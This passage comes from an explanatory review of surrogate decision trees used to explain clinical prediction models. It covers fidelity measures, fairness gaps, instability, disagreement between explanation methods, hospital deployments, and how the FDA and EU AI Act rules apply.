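These measures can differ widely on intensive-care data. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network and a logistic regression to predict death from 21,139 intensive-care records, then fitted a small decision tree to each model's labels. The network flagged about 8% of patients, so a tree that predicted survival for everyone would have matched it about 92% of the time. The fitted tree's AUC against the network's labels was 0.734, which means that, given one patient the network flagged and one it didn't, the tree ranked them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

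The table sets this result beside figures from other clinical studies of single trees.

| Study | Model copied | Measure | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Random forest for diabetes | AUC against its labels | 0.94 |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Network for death in intensive care | AUC against its labels | 0.734 |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Logistic regression for the same outcome | AUC against its labels | 0.846 |
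| Wu and colleagues | Network trained to be easy to copy, death in hospital with sepsis | Matching labels | 81% |
| *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* | Treatment-benefit models in four trials | Matching labels | 77.6% to 82.3% |
| Panigutti and colleagues | Network for next diagnoses, local trees | F1 on altered histories | 0.79 to 0.89 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the measures, outcomes and tree sizes all differ. Bastani's group measured the highest figure, 0.94, on only about 173 patients, of whom about 20 would have had diabetes. The rule list and the ordinary decision tree they fitted to the same forest scored no higher than 0.87.

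The heart-failure models were not black boxes. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* estimated each patient's benefit with a linear formula, which multiplies each of the patient's measurements by a fixed weight and adds the results. A three-level tree can only approximate that smooth slope in a few steps. So low fidelity doesn't have to mean that the model was very complicated, because sometimes a tree is poorly suited to the model's form. The intensive-care results also support this, since an additive model reached an AUC of 0.995 against the logistic regression's labels and 0.906 against the network's, well above the trees in both cases.

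Larger trees match the model better but are harder to read. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, compared tree size with fidelity on credit-risk data for three kinds of model. Trees with 101 to 113 nodes (questions plus final boxes, or leaves) matched 94% to 95% of the models' labels, while a perfect match took 271 to 353 nodes. Even the smaller trees had more than 50 leaves, and users in Bastani's project struggled beyond 32 leaves. On a cancer dataset, however, perfect fidelity took only 32 nodes on average, so the tree size needed depends heavily on the data.

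A small tree can also get a fairly high fidelity score while leaving out most of the inputs. *An interpretable machine learning model of cross-sectional U.S. county-level obesity prevalence* fitted a tree with nine leaves to a random forest's predictions for counties rather than patients. The tree used 4 of 64 variables and reproduced 75.7% of the variation in the forest's predictions. A reader can't tell from this R² alone whether the forest made little use of the other 60 variables or whether they account for much of the variation the tree missed.

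Che et al. and Tanna et al. reported how accurate their surrogates were but not how well they matched the original models. Accuracy can't replace a fidelity score, because a model and a tree that are each right about 80 patients in 100 might agree on all 100, or on as few as 60 if they make their mistakes on different patients.

### A good average can hide a badly served group

Suppose a tree agrees with a network for 96% of 900 younger patients and 76% of 100 older ones. It matches the network's prediction for 864 + 76 = 940 patients, so its overall fidelity is 94%. The older patients are a tenth of the total but account for 24 of the 60 mismatches. A doctor on a geriatric ward who relied on the tree would be misled about the network's prediction for about one patient in four.

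Balagopalan and colleagues propose two measures of this problem. The first is how far fidelity for the worst group falls below the overall average, which is 18 points in the example. The second is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. The example has only two groups, so this is the 20-point difference between them.

In the intensive-care data, the trees' fidelity differed between men and women, although neither the models nor the trees received the patient's sex as an input. Fidelity, measured by AUC, differed by 3.0 points for the tree that copied the network and by 8.1 points for the tree that copied the logistic regression. The share of matching labels differed less, by 2.0 and 1.2 points. Both trees had lower fidelity for the sex with fewer patients in the data. The 8.1-point gap is more than twice the 3.6-point gap between men and women in the logistic regression's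 own AUC for predicting deaths. A hospital could therefore check that a model works about equally well for both sexes and still give one sex noticeably worse explanations.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The test set had about 2,100 records, and the logistic regression flagged only 4% of patients, so the AUCs for men and women depend on roughly 85 flagged cases in total. The paper reports a spread of 0.8 points across five repeat runs, but the logistic regression's results hardly changed between runs, so the spread probably understates how much the gap would vary with new patients.

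Larger gaps appeared outside medicine. The paper's headline figure of 21 points is for LIME, on data about law students from five racial groups. For a decision tree that copied the same network, fidelity for the worst group was 11.5 points below average.

Simple remedies had mixed results. The researchers duplicated records from the smaller group until the tree's training data had equal numbers of each sex. This looked promising for the intensive-care network but made the gap for the logistic regression much larger. They also rebuilt the models and trees from ten variables that carried almost no information about sex. The gap in matching labels then fell to 0.6 points or less, but AUC gaps of up to 6.6 points remained for the trees. The new models flagged only about 3% of patients, which makes AUC very sensitive to a few cases.

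Unequal fidelity can also make a biased model look fair. Suppose a model flags 12% of men and 8% of women, a difference of 4 points, while its tree flags 10% of each. The tree is 2 points too low for men and 2 points too high for women, and the two errors together hide the whole difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general rule. If D is the difference between two groups in the share flagged, and e is the tree's average signed error (its output minus the model's) within a group, then

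D(tree) − D(model) = e(group 1) − e(group 2).

In the example, 0 − 4 = −2 − 2. An auditor who read only the tree would find no difference between men and women, even if nobody built the tree to mislead. Equal signed errors don't guarantee a good match, because a tree could flag the same share of women as the model but not the same individuals.

The paper's claim that these gaps lead to worse decisions is weaker, because it comes from a simulation of an admissions officer. The researchers took some of the officer's probabilities of deciding correctly from a study in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews, and assumed the rest. The simulation does not show how clinicians respond to fidelity. Equal fidelity also might not be enough for fairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) distinguishes equal explanations from an equal ability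 to understand and act on them.

### Fidelity can fall when the patients change

The 94% fidelity in the example depends on the share of the hospital's patients who are older. If that share rises from 10% to 40%, overall fidelity falls to 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 76% = 88%, although neither the network nor the tree has changed. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) measures this kind of loss by comparing each explanation's fidelity on the training data with its fidelity on shifted data, for health records among others, and reports the percentage drop. In the example, the fall from 94% to 88% is a drop of 6.4%.

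A change in how staff record information can have a similar effect. Bastani and colleagues found that 10% of patients at one healthcare provider had a recorded diagnosis of impaired fasting glucose, an early sign of diabetes, compared with 1% at another. The first provider may have screened patients or kept records more diligently. The diagnosis was a strong predictor at the first provider but not at the second. The researchers built a separate forest and tree for each provider, so they didn't measure how much fidelity a tree would lose if it were used at another. But a tree fitted where the diagnosis is rare is unlikely to use it, and could then miss part of what the model does where the diagnosis is common.

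More data from the original hospital wouldn't necessarily help. If the hospital has many 50-year-old patients but few 90-year-olds, a developer can learn precisely how the model treats 50-year-olds but almost nothing about how it treats 90-year-olds. Synthetic patients can help only if the program that generates them produces enough realistic 90-year-olds.

### The same outputs can come from different variables

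Suppose the earlier network, which relies on how many blood tests the night staff ordered, flags any patient with more than ten. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 100, and 95 of those also breathe fast, as do 5 of the other 900. A tree that uses only breathing rate would match the network on 990 patients, giving a fidelity of 99% and an AUC of 0.97. It would be an excellent surrogate by any of the usual measures, even though it gives the wrong reason for the network's alarms.

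If the hospital then starts ordering a dozen routine tests for every patient, the network flags everyone while the tree's predictions stay the same, so fidelity falls sharply. Before that change, comparing the two models' outputs on the hospital's own records would have shown little sign of a problem.

Clinical data contain many variables that could substitute for each other in this way. Che and colleagues listed the most important variables in each of their mimics for predicting death. One mimic's list included the oxygenation index, a measure of lung function that doctors calculate from airway pressure, inspired oxygen and blood oxygen. Other mimics relied on airway pressure and the ratio of blood oxygen to inspired oxygen, which together contain the same information. A tree could use either the index or the other two variables and give nearly the same predictions.

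Two of the mimics had almost identical AUCs of 0.767 but shared only one of their top four variables, the change in the oxygen ratio. One mimic's other three were airway pressure and two measures of blood acidity, while the other's were two general risk scores and whether the admission was unplanned. The mimics copied different networks, one of which never received the risk scores, so neither list is necessarily wrong, but a reader can learn little from an AUC about which variables produced it. No variable made up more than 7% of the total importance in any mortality mimic, so small changes could easily have reordered the lists.

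A housing-price example in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* shows how hard such differences are to interpret. The study trained one neural network on actual prices and another to copy a random forest. The copy's predictions had a correlation of about 0.97 with the forest's. For the same house, the number of rooms raised the predicted price in the first network and lowered it in the copy. The study concludes that the forest and the first network follow different rules. That may be right, but a correlation of 0.97 can't rule out the possibility that the copy uses different rules from the forest.

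To learn which variables a model uses, someone has to change them and watch the output. *Evaluating Explainability*, the framework for medical imaging, describes a deletion test in which the tester removes or alters one input at a time and checks whether the inputs the explanation ranks as most important affect the output most. A tester could change only the number of blood tests. If the alarm switches off, the tree has left out a variable that affects the model's output.

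The framework's other main test, which scrambles the model's internal settings and checks whether the explanation changes, is less useful for trees. A surrogate tree refitted to the scrambled model would almost certainly change, because the outputs it learns from have changed. It would therefore pass the test even if the original tree used the wrong variables.

### A new sample can produce a different tree

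Correlated variables also make trees unstable. At each step the program picks the question that best separates the model's predictions, and when two questions are nearly tied, a few patients can decide between them. Suppose the candidates for the first question are one about breathing and one about blood pressure, which classify 20 patients differently. The breathing question matches the model for 11 of them, so the program picks it. If the developer drew another 20 such patients from the same population, there would be about a one in four chance that the blood-pressure question matched more of them. Everything below the first question might then change as well.

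Bastani and colleagues say the main difficulty in proving that their extracted tree converges is that a tiny error in estimating how good each question is can change which one ranks first. For yes-or-no features, the number of samples in their guarantee grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest lead that the best question has over the runner-up anywhere in the tree. If the lead shrinks from 0.02 to 0.002, the guarantee requires 100 times as many samples. Invented patients are easy to generate, so this may be feasible. But the proof assumes that the model and the distribution of patients are fixed. If the hospital collects new records and retrains the model, both change, and extra invented patients don't remove that source of instability.

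None of this shows up in a fidelity score, because two quite different trees can match the model equally well. Two trees with 94% fidelity can disagree about 12% of patients if their mismatches fall on different people. A doctor who saw one tree last year and the other this year could reasonably conclude that the network had changed. Wu and colleagues got fairly consistent trees, but they used an artificial problem and a network trained to be easy to copy, so ordinary hospital data may well give less consistent results.

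Explanations can also shift with small changes in the patient. A man whose breathing rate goes from 24 to 25 crosses the tree's first cut-off and gets a different rule, even if the network's estimate of his risk has barely moved. *Evaluating Explainability* found a related problem on synthetic mammograms, where two kinds of heat map changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and with rotation of the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Its framework puts checking consistency first, before checking whether the explanation is plausible or reflects the model's reasons.

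### Explanation methods disagree with one another

Other kinds of explanation often conflict too, so comparing a tree with one of them may not settle a developer's doubts about it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The study covered methods that score each feature's contribution, such as LIME and SHAP, and included no surrogate trees, clinicians or medical data.

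The simplest of its measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k.

Suppose one method lists breathing rate, blood pressure and lactate as the main reasons for the man's alarm, and another lists blood tests, breathing rate and age. They share one feature of three, so their agreement is 0.33. Stricter versions of this measure also require shared features to have the same rank or to push the prediction in the same direction.

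Krishna's group compared six explanation methods on data about criminal defendants, loans, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but these data had only seven features and the comparison used the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three. On news articles, where every word is a feature, the share of top words with the same rank was below 0.1 for most pairs. The methods tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. Hospital models often have dozens or hundreds of inputs, which suggests that explanations of them could disagree a lot, though the study didn't test this.

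One cause is that the methods measure different things. LIME's weights describe how the model behaves near the case, while SHAP's shares have to add up to the prediction. SHAP can therefore score perfectly on fidelity by construction, and in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments it matched every model exactly when it used all the features. That perfect score doesn't show whether SHAP or LIME better explains why the man's alarm went off.

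Practitioners have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked how they would resolve the conflict, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or indicated that the participant did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that explanation methods disagree less, much as Wu trains a network so that a tree can approximate it more easily. Reducing disagreement could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

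### What a useful fidelity report would contain

A single fidelity percentage leaves out most of what a hospital needs to know. The table shows an invented report for a tree that explains a neural network used as a ward alarm. The network flags patients whose predicted risk is 50% or more, and it flagged 50 of the 1,000 patients in the test.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| All patients | Tree matches network for 976 of 1,000 |
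| Network's alarms | Tree raises 38 of 50, plus 12 that the network does not |
| Network's risk estimate between 40% and 60% | 42 of 60 match |
| Patients aged 80 or over | 90 of 100 match |
| Patients under 80 | 886 of 900 match |
| New patients, six months later | 952 of 1,000 match |
| Patients in the same leaf as the man | Network flags 17 of 20 |

The tree agrees with the network in 97.6% of cases overall, but it misses about a quarter of the network's alarms. Most of the mismatches (18 of 24) fall near the alarm threshold, where agreement is only 70%. A small difference changes the advice for these patients, and they are often the ones the doctor is least sure about.

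When agreement between the tree and the network is reported by patient group, the report should include the size of each group and a measure other than the share of matching labels. If the network flags very few patients in a group, a tree that never flags any of them will still match the network on nearly all of them. Results should also be broken down by groups that matter locally, which for a surgical ward might mean type of operation as well as age and sex.

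A hospital can easily repeat the check on later patients every month without waiting to learn who deteriorated, since fidelity doesn't depend on outcomes. In the invented report, mismatches rose from 24 to 48 in six months, which would be a good reason to refit the tree or stop showing it. How much disagreement is tolerable depends on the use, and *Evaluating Explainability* sets no minimum fidelity.

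The software has already run the network on the patient at hand, so it only needs to run the tree to check whether the two agree about him. If they don't, it shouldn't present the tree as an explanation of the alarm. It can also report how often the tree and the network agree on patients in his leaf. Di Castro and Bertini calculate fidelity for every node of their trees, and *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension* prints the split of a random forest's predictions in each leaf, which gives much the same information. These rates are uncertain in small leaves. A match of 17 in 20 is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

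A local tree needs a slightly different score. *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, which deals with text, uses the share of the case's neighbours on which the tree and the model agree. If the network flags all 250 of the man's neighbours, even a tree with no questions will get a perfect score. The report should therefore also give the mix of predictions among the neighbours.

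A developer could test the man's rule directly by inventing 200 patients who breathe more than 24 times a minute and have a systolic pressure below 100, varying everything else, including the number of blood tests, and running the network on them. *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy* (2026), which uses logic-based rules rather than surrogate trees, similarly generated random synthetic samples for each explanation and ran the model on them. If the network flagged 190 of the 200 patients, the rule would be close to a sufficient reason for the alarm. If it flagged only 60, something outside the tree would be driving the prediction. Some of the invented patients might be unlike anyone the hospital has treated, so a clinician should look through them before anyone relies on the count.

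## Have hospitals used such trees, and do the rules ask for them?

No published account describes a hospital using a tree surrogate in routine care, either to explain a black-box predictor or to replace it. Published studies have only tested such trees on stored records or shown them to small groups of clinicians. A hospital may still be using one, since hospitals and vendors don't publish everything they use. US and EU rules don't require surrogate trees, but both call for information that a tree might help provide.

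| How far it got | Tree surrogates | Work without a surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on stored records | Mimics of networks for children in intensive care; three-level trees for heart-failure treatment; tree for sudden cardiac death | Most explanation methods in cancer imaging |
| Shown to clinicians | Extracted diabetes tree (three physicians); trees for sepsis (one specialist); Doctor XAI's rules | Cerebral palsy predictor for infants; deterioration alerts with three ranked factors |
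| Used in care | No published case | Sepsis Watch at Duke; Korean cardiac-arrest alarm |

### A tree for sudden cardiac death

An implanted defibrillator can prevent sudden cardiac death, but doctors find it hard to measure an individual's risk. In *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays* (2020), Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger trained a random forest to estimate this risk and then fitted a single small tree to the forest's predictions. Their data came from a registry of 382 patients. Over eight years, 75 of them died suddenly or had a defibrillator fire to stop a dangerous heart rhythm.

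The forest had about 50 variables available, and the tree uses five of them in seven questions. The first question is whether the patient has ever been hospitalized for heart failure. Later questions concern the size of the heart's main pumping chamber, two measures of scarring from MRI scans, and a blood marker of inflammation. Each of the eight leaves gives a one-year risk of sudden cardiac death.

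This tree reproduces 88% of the variation in the forest's predictions (R² = 0.88), which is high for a tree that fits on one screen, but the first question alone accounts for 66.6%. Among patients who give the same answer to that question, the other six questions reproduce only about 65% of the remaining variation. For a cardiologist comparing two patients who have never been in hospital for heart failure, the tree would therefore be a less accurate guide to the forest's predictions than 0.88 suggests. The score may also be somewhat too high, because the published procedure obtains predictions for patients outside the forest's training data but doesn't include a step that keeps patients back to test the tree.

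The first question also needs checking because the paper's table of patient characteristics lists a heart-failure hospitalisation for 19 of the 75 patients who had an event and for none of the other 307. Risk factors rarely separate two groups so cleanly. The researchers may, for example, have counted only admissions that came before a dangerous rhythm, which would exclude every patient without an event. If so, the forest's predictions partly reflect how the researchers counted admissions, and the tree reproduces those predictions with high fidelity.

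Wongvibulsin and colleagues expected the tree to help clinicians trust the forest, but did not test it with clinicians and left focus groups to later research. They also suggested that a tree with a high R² could replace the forest for new predictions, but using it this way would require separate evidence of the tree's accuracy.

### Surrogates are rare in cancer imaging

Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to cancer scans. Of these, 305 relied on methods that explain a model after training. Only 5 of the 305 (1.6%) used simplification or a surrogate, while 163 used visual methods such as heat maps and 111 scored the importance of features.

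Those five were not necessarily trees. The review's examples are a set of rules that mimics a black-box model for diagnosing human papillomavirus, a system of fuzzy rules (whose conditions can be partly true), and a curve fitted to the outline of a region on a scan. Fotopoulos and colleagues found that most such work had not gone beyond concepts or proofs of concept, and they cite concerns about fidelity and reproducibility.

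The low count partly reflects the type of data. A tree needs inputs a reader can recognise, such as breathing rate, but a scan consists of pixels. The reviewers also counted three studies of local explanations such as LIME under feature scores, although LIME fits a local surrogate. Surrogates may be more common for vital signs and laboratory results, which the review did not cover.

Other explanation methods were not widely used in hospitals either. Of the 371 studies, 45 (12%) reported that their model was at least partly integrated into a decision-support system. The share rose from 6% of the studies published up to 2023 to 17% of those from 2024. About half of the studies validated their explanations in some way, usually by asking experts whether the explanations made sense. Experts could easily have approved an explanation that was plausible but unfaithful to the model. Only ten studies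 relied on quantitative measures, and most of those measures assessed the model's predictions instead of its explanations.

Regulatory clearance is little evidence of how a tool affects clinicians. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier review of AI devices authorised in the United States, in which only 33 of 717 radiology devices had been tested prospectively and only 56 had been tested with a human in the loop.

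### Predictors that reached the clinic without a tree

Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. This deep-learning system estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses on a rapid-response team monitor the scores and phone the emergency physician about patients who may need treatment. Sendak, Elish and colleagues, who developed and evaluated the system, described their approach in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020). They put much of their effort into defining the problem with clinicians, building relationships with staff, respecting professional judgment and collecting feedback, and did not rely on making the model interpretable.

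At Duke, the physician can question the nurse who telephones, but the nurse can't see how the network reached its prediction either. Duke's experience shows that a hospital can adopt a black-box predictor without a surrogate tree, but not whether a tree would have improved decisions.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it turned a neural network into a tool for cerebral palsy specialists. The network estimates an infant's risk from a three-minute video. The team assumed at first that clinicians would want technical explanations. The tool was a prototype and was not used in care. Three clinicians saw its predictions for nine infants, but only after they had decided on each child's care.

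The developers had tried several explanation methods, but none satisfied clinicians. When asked what they needed, the clinicians couldn't say. So the team showed them only a risk score and waited for questions. The first infant's score was 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

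The team responded with a graph of the network's predicted risk in each five-second window. For the third infant, the overall predicted risk was 8% and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs. With the graph, they could compare their own reading of the video with the network's predictions.

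The eighth infant was a harder test because the network estimated a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and further assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they wanted to watch the child more closely.

An explainable-AI specialist on the team was surprised that the clinicians did not demand detailed explanations, though they did want to know which part of the video to look at. Unlike a surrogate tree, the graph plots the network's own outputs, so the clinicians didn't have to worry about whether a second model matched the first. But the graph doesn't show the reasons for those outputs. A high score for one window could come from the infant's fist or from something in the background.

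A tree used on a ward could be useful in the same way if it prompted the doctor to count the man's breaths, regardless of what the network had relied on. The Norwegian study is weak evidence for this because it involved three clinicians at one hospital, none of whom saw a tree. It recorded how they reacted to the predictions, not whether their final judgments were right.

### The US test of independent review

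The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The current version of this guidance dates from 29 January 2026. In simplified form, the conditions are:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from tests or monitors, or patterns in those signals.
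2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device and comes under FDA oversight, though a hospital may still be able to use it. The fourth condition therefore helps decide which software the agency regulates, and does not impose a general duty to explain every prediction. The conditions are law, and the guidance gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of them.

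The alarm for the man in intensive care would count as a device no matter how good its tree was. FDA lists a very similar case, software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings and alerts staff to signs of deterioration, and concludes that it fails all four conditions. FDA also counts a sepsis alert based on a patient's medical information as a device. It reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency makes people more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions.

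Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical". An alarm that predicts events eight hours ahead would probably count as time-critical, because the FDA treats software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device.

A surrogate tree could matter more for slower decisions, such as whether to implant a defibrillator. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other conditions. The cardiac-death forest is harder to classify because it uses MRI measurements. The software would fail the first condition if it took those measurements from the scans itself, but it might pass if a radiologist supplied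 them in a report. Even then, the developer might have to show that each input has an accepted link to the risk. This is an interpretation, because the guidance does not cover this exact case.

FDA recommends meeting the fourth condition by telling clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and on what kinds of patients. The clinician should also get relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The agency adds that it helps to see how the software's logic applied to that patient. A tree could help show this, but it would not provide most of the other information.

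In one of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still fails the fourth condition because of three problems taken together: clinicians can't tell exactly which inputs it considers, they don't get enough detail about the training and test data, and they don't learn which key variables influenced the recommendation. A tree might address the third problem, but not the first two.

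It is debatable whether an approximate tree would solve even the third problem. The guidance doesn't mention surrogates or set a minimum fidelity, and it allows developers to use alternative approaches. A developer could argue that a high-fidelity tree fairly summarizes the basis for a recommendation. But the statute refers to the basis for the recommendation that the software presents, and here the recommendation comes from the black box. If the tree uses the man's breathing but the network relied on his blood tests, the doctor isn't reviewing the actual basis for the recommendation.

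The second argument seems stronger, at least when the developer shows the tree without reporting its fidelity to the model or listing all the model's inputs. The problem does not arise if the tree itself makes the recommendation, because the patient's path through the tree is then the basis for it. An interpretable model trained directly on outcomes would also avoid the problem.

These rules could change. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the FDA plans to prioritize new guidance on AI, among other topics, in the 2027 fiscal year. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Such a framework could cover systems like Sepsis Watch.

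### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers many hospital predictors as devices, and the AI Act adds duties for those that are "high-risk". An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

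Three articles of the Act bear most directly on explanations:

| Article | What it requires | When it applies to hospital predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The hospital must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy and known risks | 2 August 2028 for medical devices; 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Same dates as Article 13 |
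| 86, explanation of decisions | A person significantly affected by a decision can ask the hospital for the AI's role in it and the main elements of the decision | Annex III uses only; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

Articles 13 and 14 therefore did not yet apply to hospital predictors in late 2026. None of the three articles mentions surrogate trees or fidelity, so whether a tree would satisfy them is a matter of interpretation.

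Article 13 requires enough transparency for a hospital to use the output properly, but not a full account of the model's reasoning. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". A tree could help a doctor interpret a score of 80%, but the hospital would still need to know how accurate the network is and for which patients. If a company supplies a tree, the duty to support appropriate use arguably includes telling the hospital how often the tree and the network disagree. Fotopoulos and colleagues consider it an open question whether today's opaque systems can meet the transparency requirements.

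A tree fits Article 14 more naturally, because the article lists available interpretation tools as an example of what can help people read an output correctly. But a tree that looked convincing and led doctors to accept more wrong warnings would undermine the article's aim of keeping them alert to automation bias. A tree also can't replace the practical power to override the system, which depends on the hospital's procedures and on the doctor having time to think.

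Article 86 gives a right to patients, not clinicians, and it concerns the hospital's decision more than the model's calculations. It doesn't cover a ward alarm that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If it did cover the man's alarm and he asked why he was treated, the hospital might answer that the alarm prompted an examination, and that the doctor then acted on the man's fast breathing and low blood pressure. The hospital wouldn't need a surrogate tree to give that answer.

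The starting date for Article 86 is less certain than the others. According to Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, while Article 86 is in a different chapter, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so patients probably can't make much use of the right in Article 86 until those rules apply in December 2027.

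The way the AI Act applies to medical devices may change again before 2028. According to the industry association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the Council preferred parallel duties and prevailed. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the main framework.

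The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament will vote in December. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Depending on the final text, Articles 13 and 14 might never apply directly to a device such as the ward alarm.

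## Can experts vet a whole model by reading its tree?

Before a ward doctor sees any alarm, someone at the hospital has to decide whether to use the predictor. A global surrogate could help because a senior clinician can read one tree in a meeting but can't check a network's output for every future patient.

Bastani and colleagues argue that experts can vet a model by reading its tree. Their main worry is confounding, where a model learns a pattern that holds in old records but leads to bad decisions when staff act on it. Such a model can score well on test patients from the same records, so measuring accuracy on them won't reveal the problem. If the tree approximates the model well, they argue, any serious confounding in the model should appear in the tree too. An expert who finds the tree's logic sound can then approve the model, and the hospital keeps the model's higher accuracy. In their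 diabetes data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.84, while the best readable model trained directly on outcomes, a rule list (a sequence of if-then-else rules), had an AUC of 0.80.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The tree matches the model closely, including for the patients affected by the fault.
2. The tree uses the same variables as the model, so that a fault shows up as a question the expert can see.
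3. The expert reads the tree correctly.
4. The expert knows enough about the patients and the hospital to recognise a bad question.

The extracted tree's fidelity score of 0.94, well above those of the other surrogates fitted to the forest, is good evidence that the tree would reveal large faults. But the tree has only 15 questions, so it can use at most 15 of the forest's 382 features. Suppose the forest wrongly gave a low risk to everyone on a certain drug, and 2% of patients took it. A tree that left out the drug would lose at most two percentage points of agreement with the forest, and an expert reading it would see nothing wrong.

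To test whether people could read the tree, Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with some background in machine learning or data science. Each student answered five questions about the tree and five similar ones about the rule list, such as whether healthy patients over 50 who take no medication are at high risk. The students were more accurate with the tree, even though it was much larger (p = 0.02). The biggest reported difference was on a question about which rules still matter once an earlier one applies, which 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the rule list. The students had no medical training and weren't looking for faults, so the test only shows how well they could read the tree, not whether experts could vet it.

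An expert could read the tree correctly and still be wrong about the forest. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, an earlier version of the work, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) therefore checked four of the questions against the forest itself. The answers from the tree were right for all four questions, and those from the rule list were right for three. This is encouraging, but four questions cover very little of what a forest with hundreds of inputs might do.

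### The diabetes model and the nail fungus

Bastani and colleagues then interviewed three physicians, telling them that the forest would help choose patients for lifestyle programmes that prevent diabetes and describing the data behind it. The physicians thought the approach was reasonable until they read the tree.

The problem was in a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol who had not had a pre-operative examination. The tree classified these patients as high risk for diabetes by default, but as low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain, red blood cells in the urine or a prescription for arthritis medication. The physicians knew of no reason why any of these would protect against diabetes. Nail fungus is, if anything, more common in people with diabetes, and extra diagnoses usually mean worse health.

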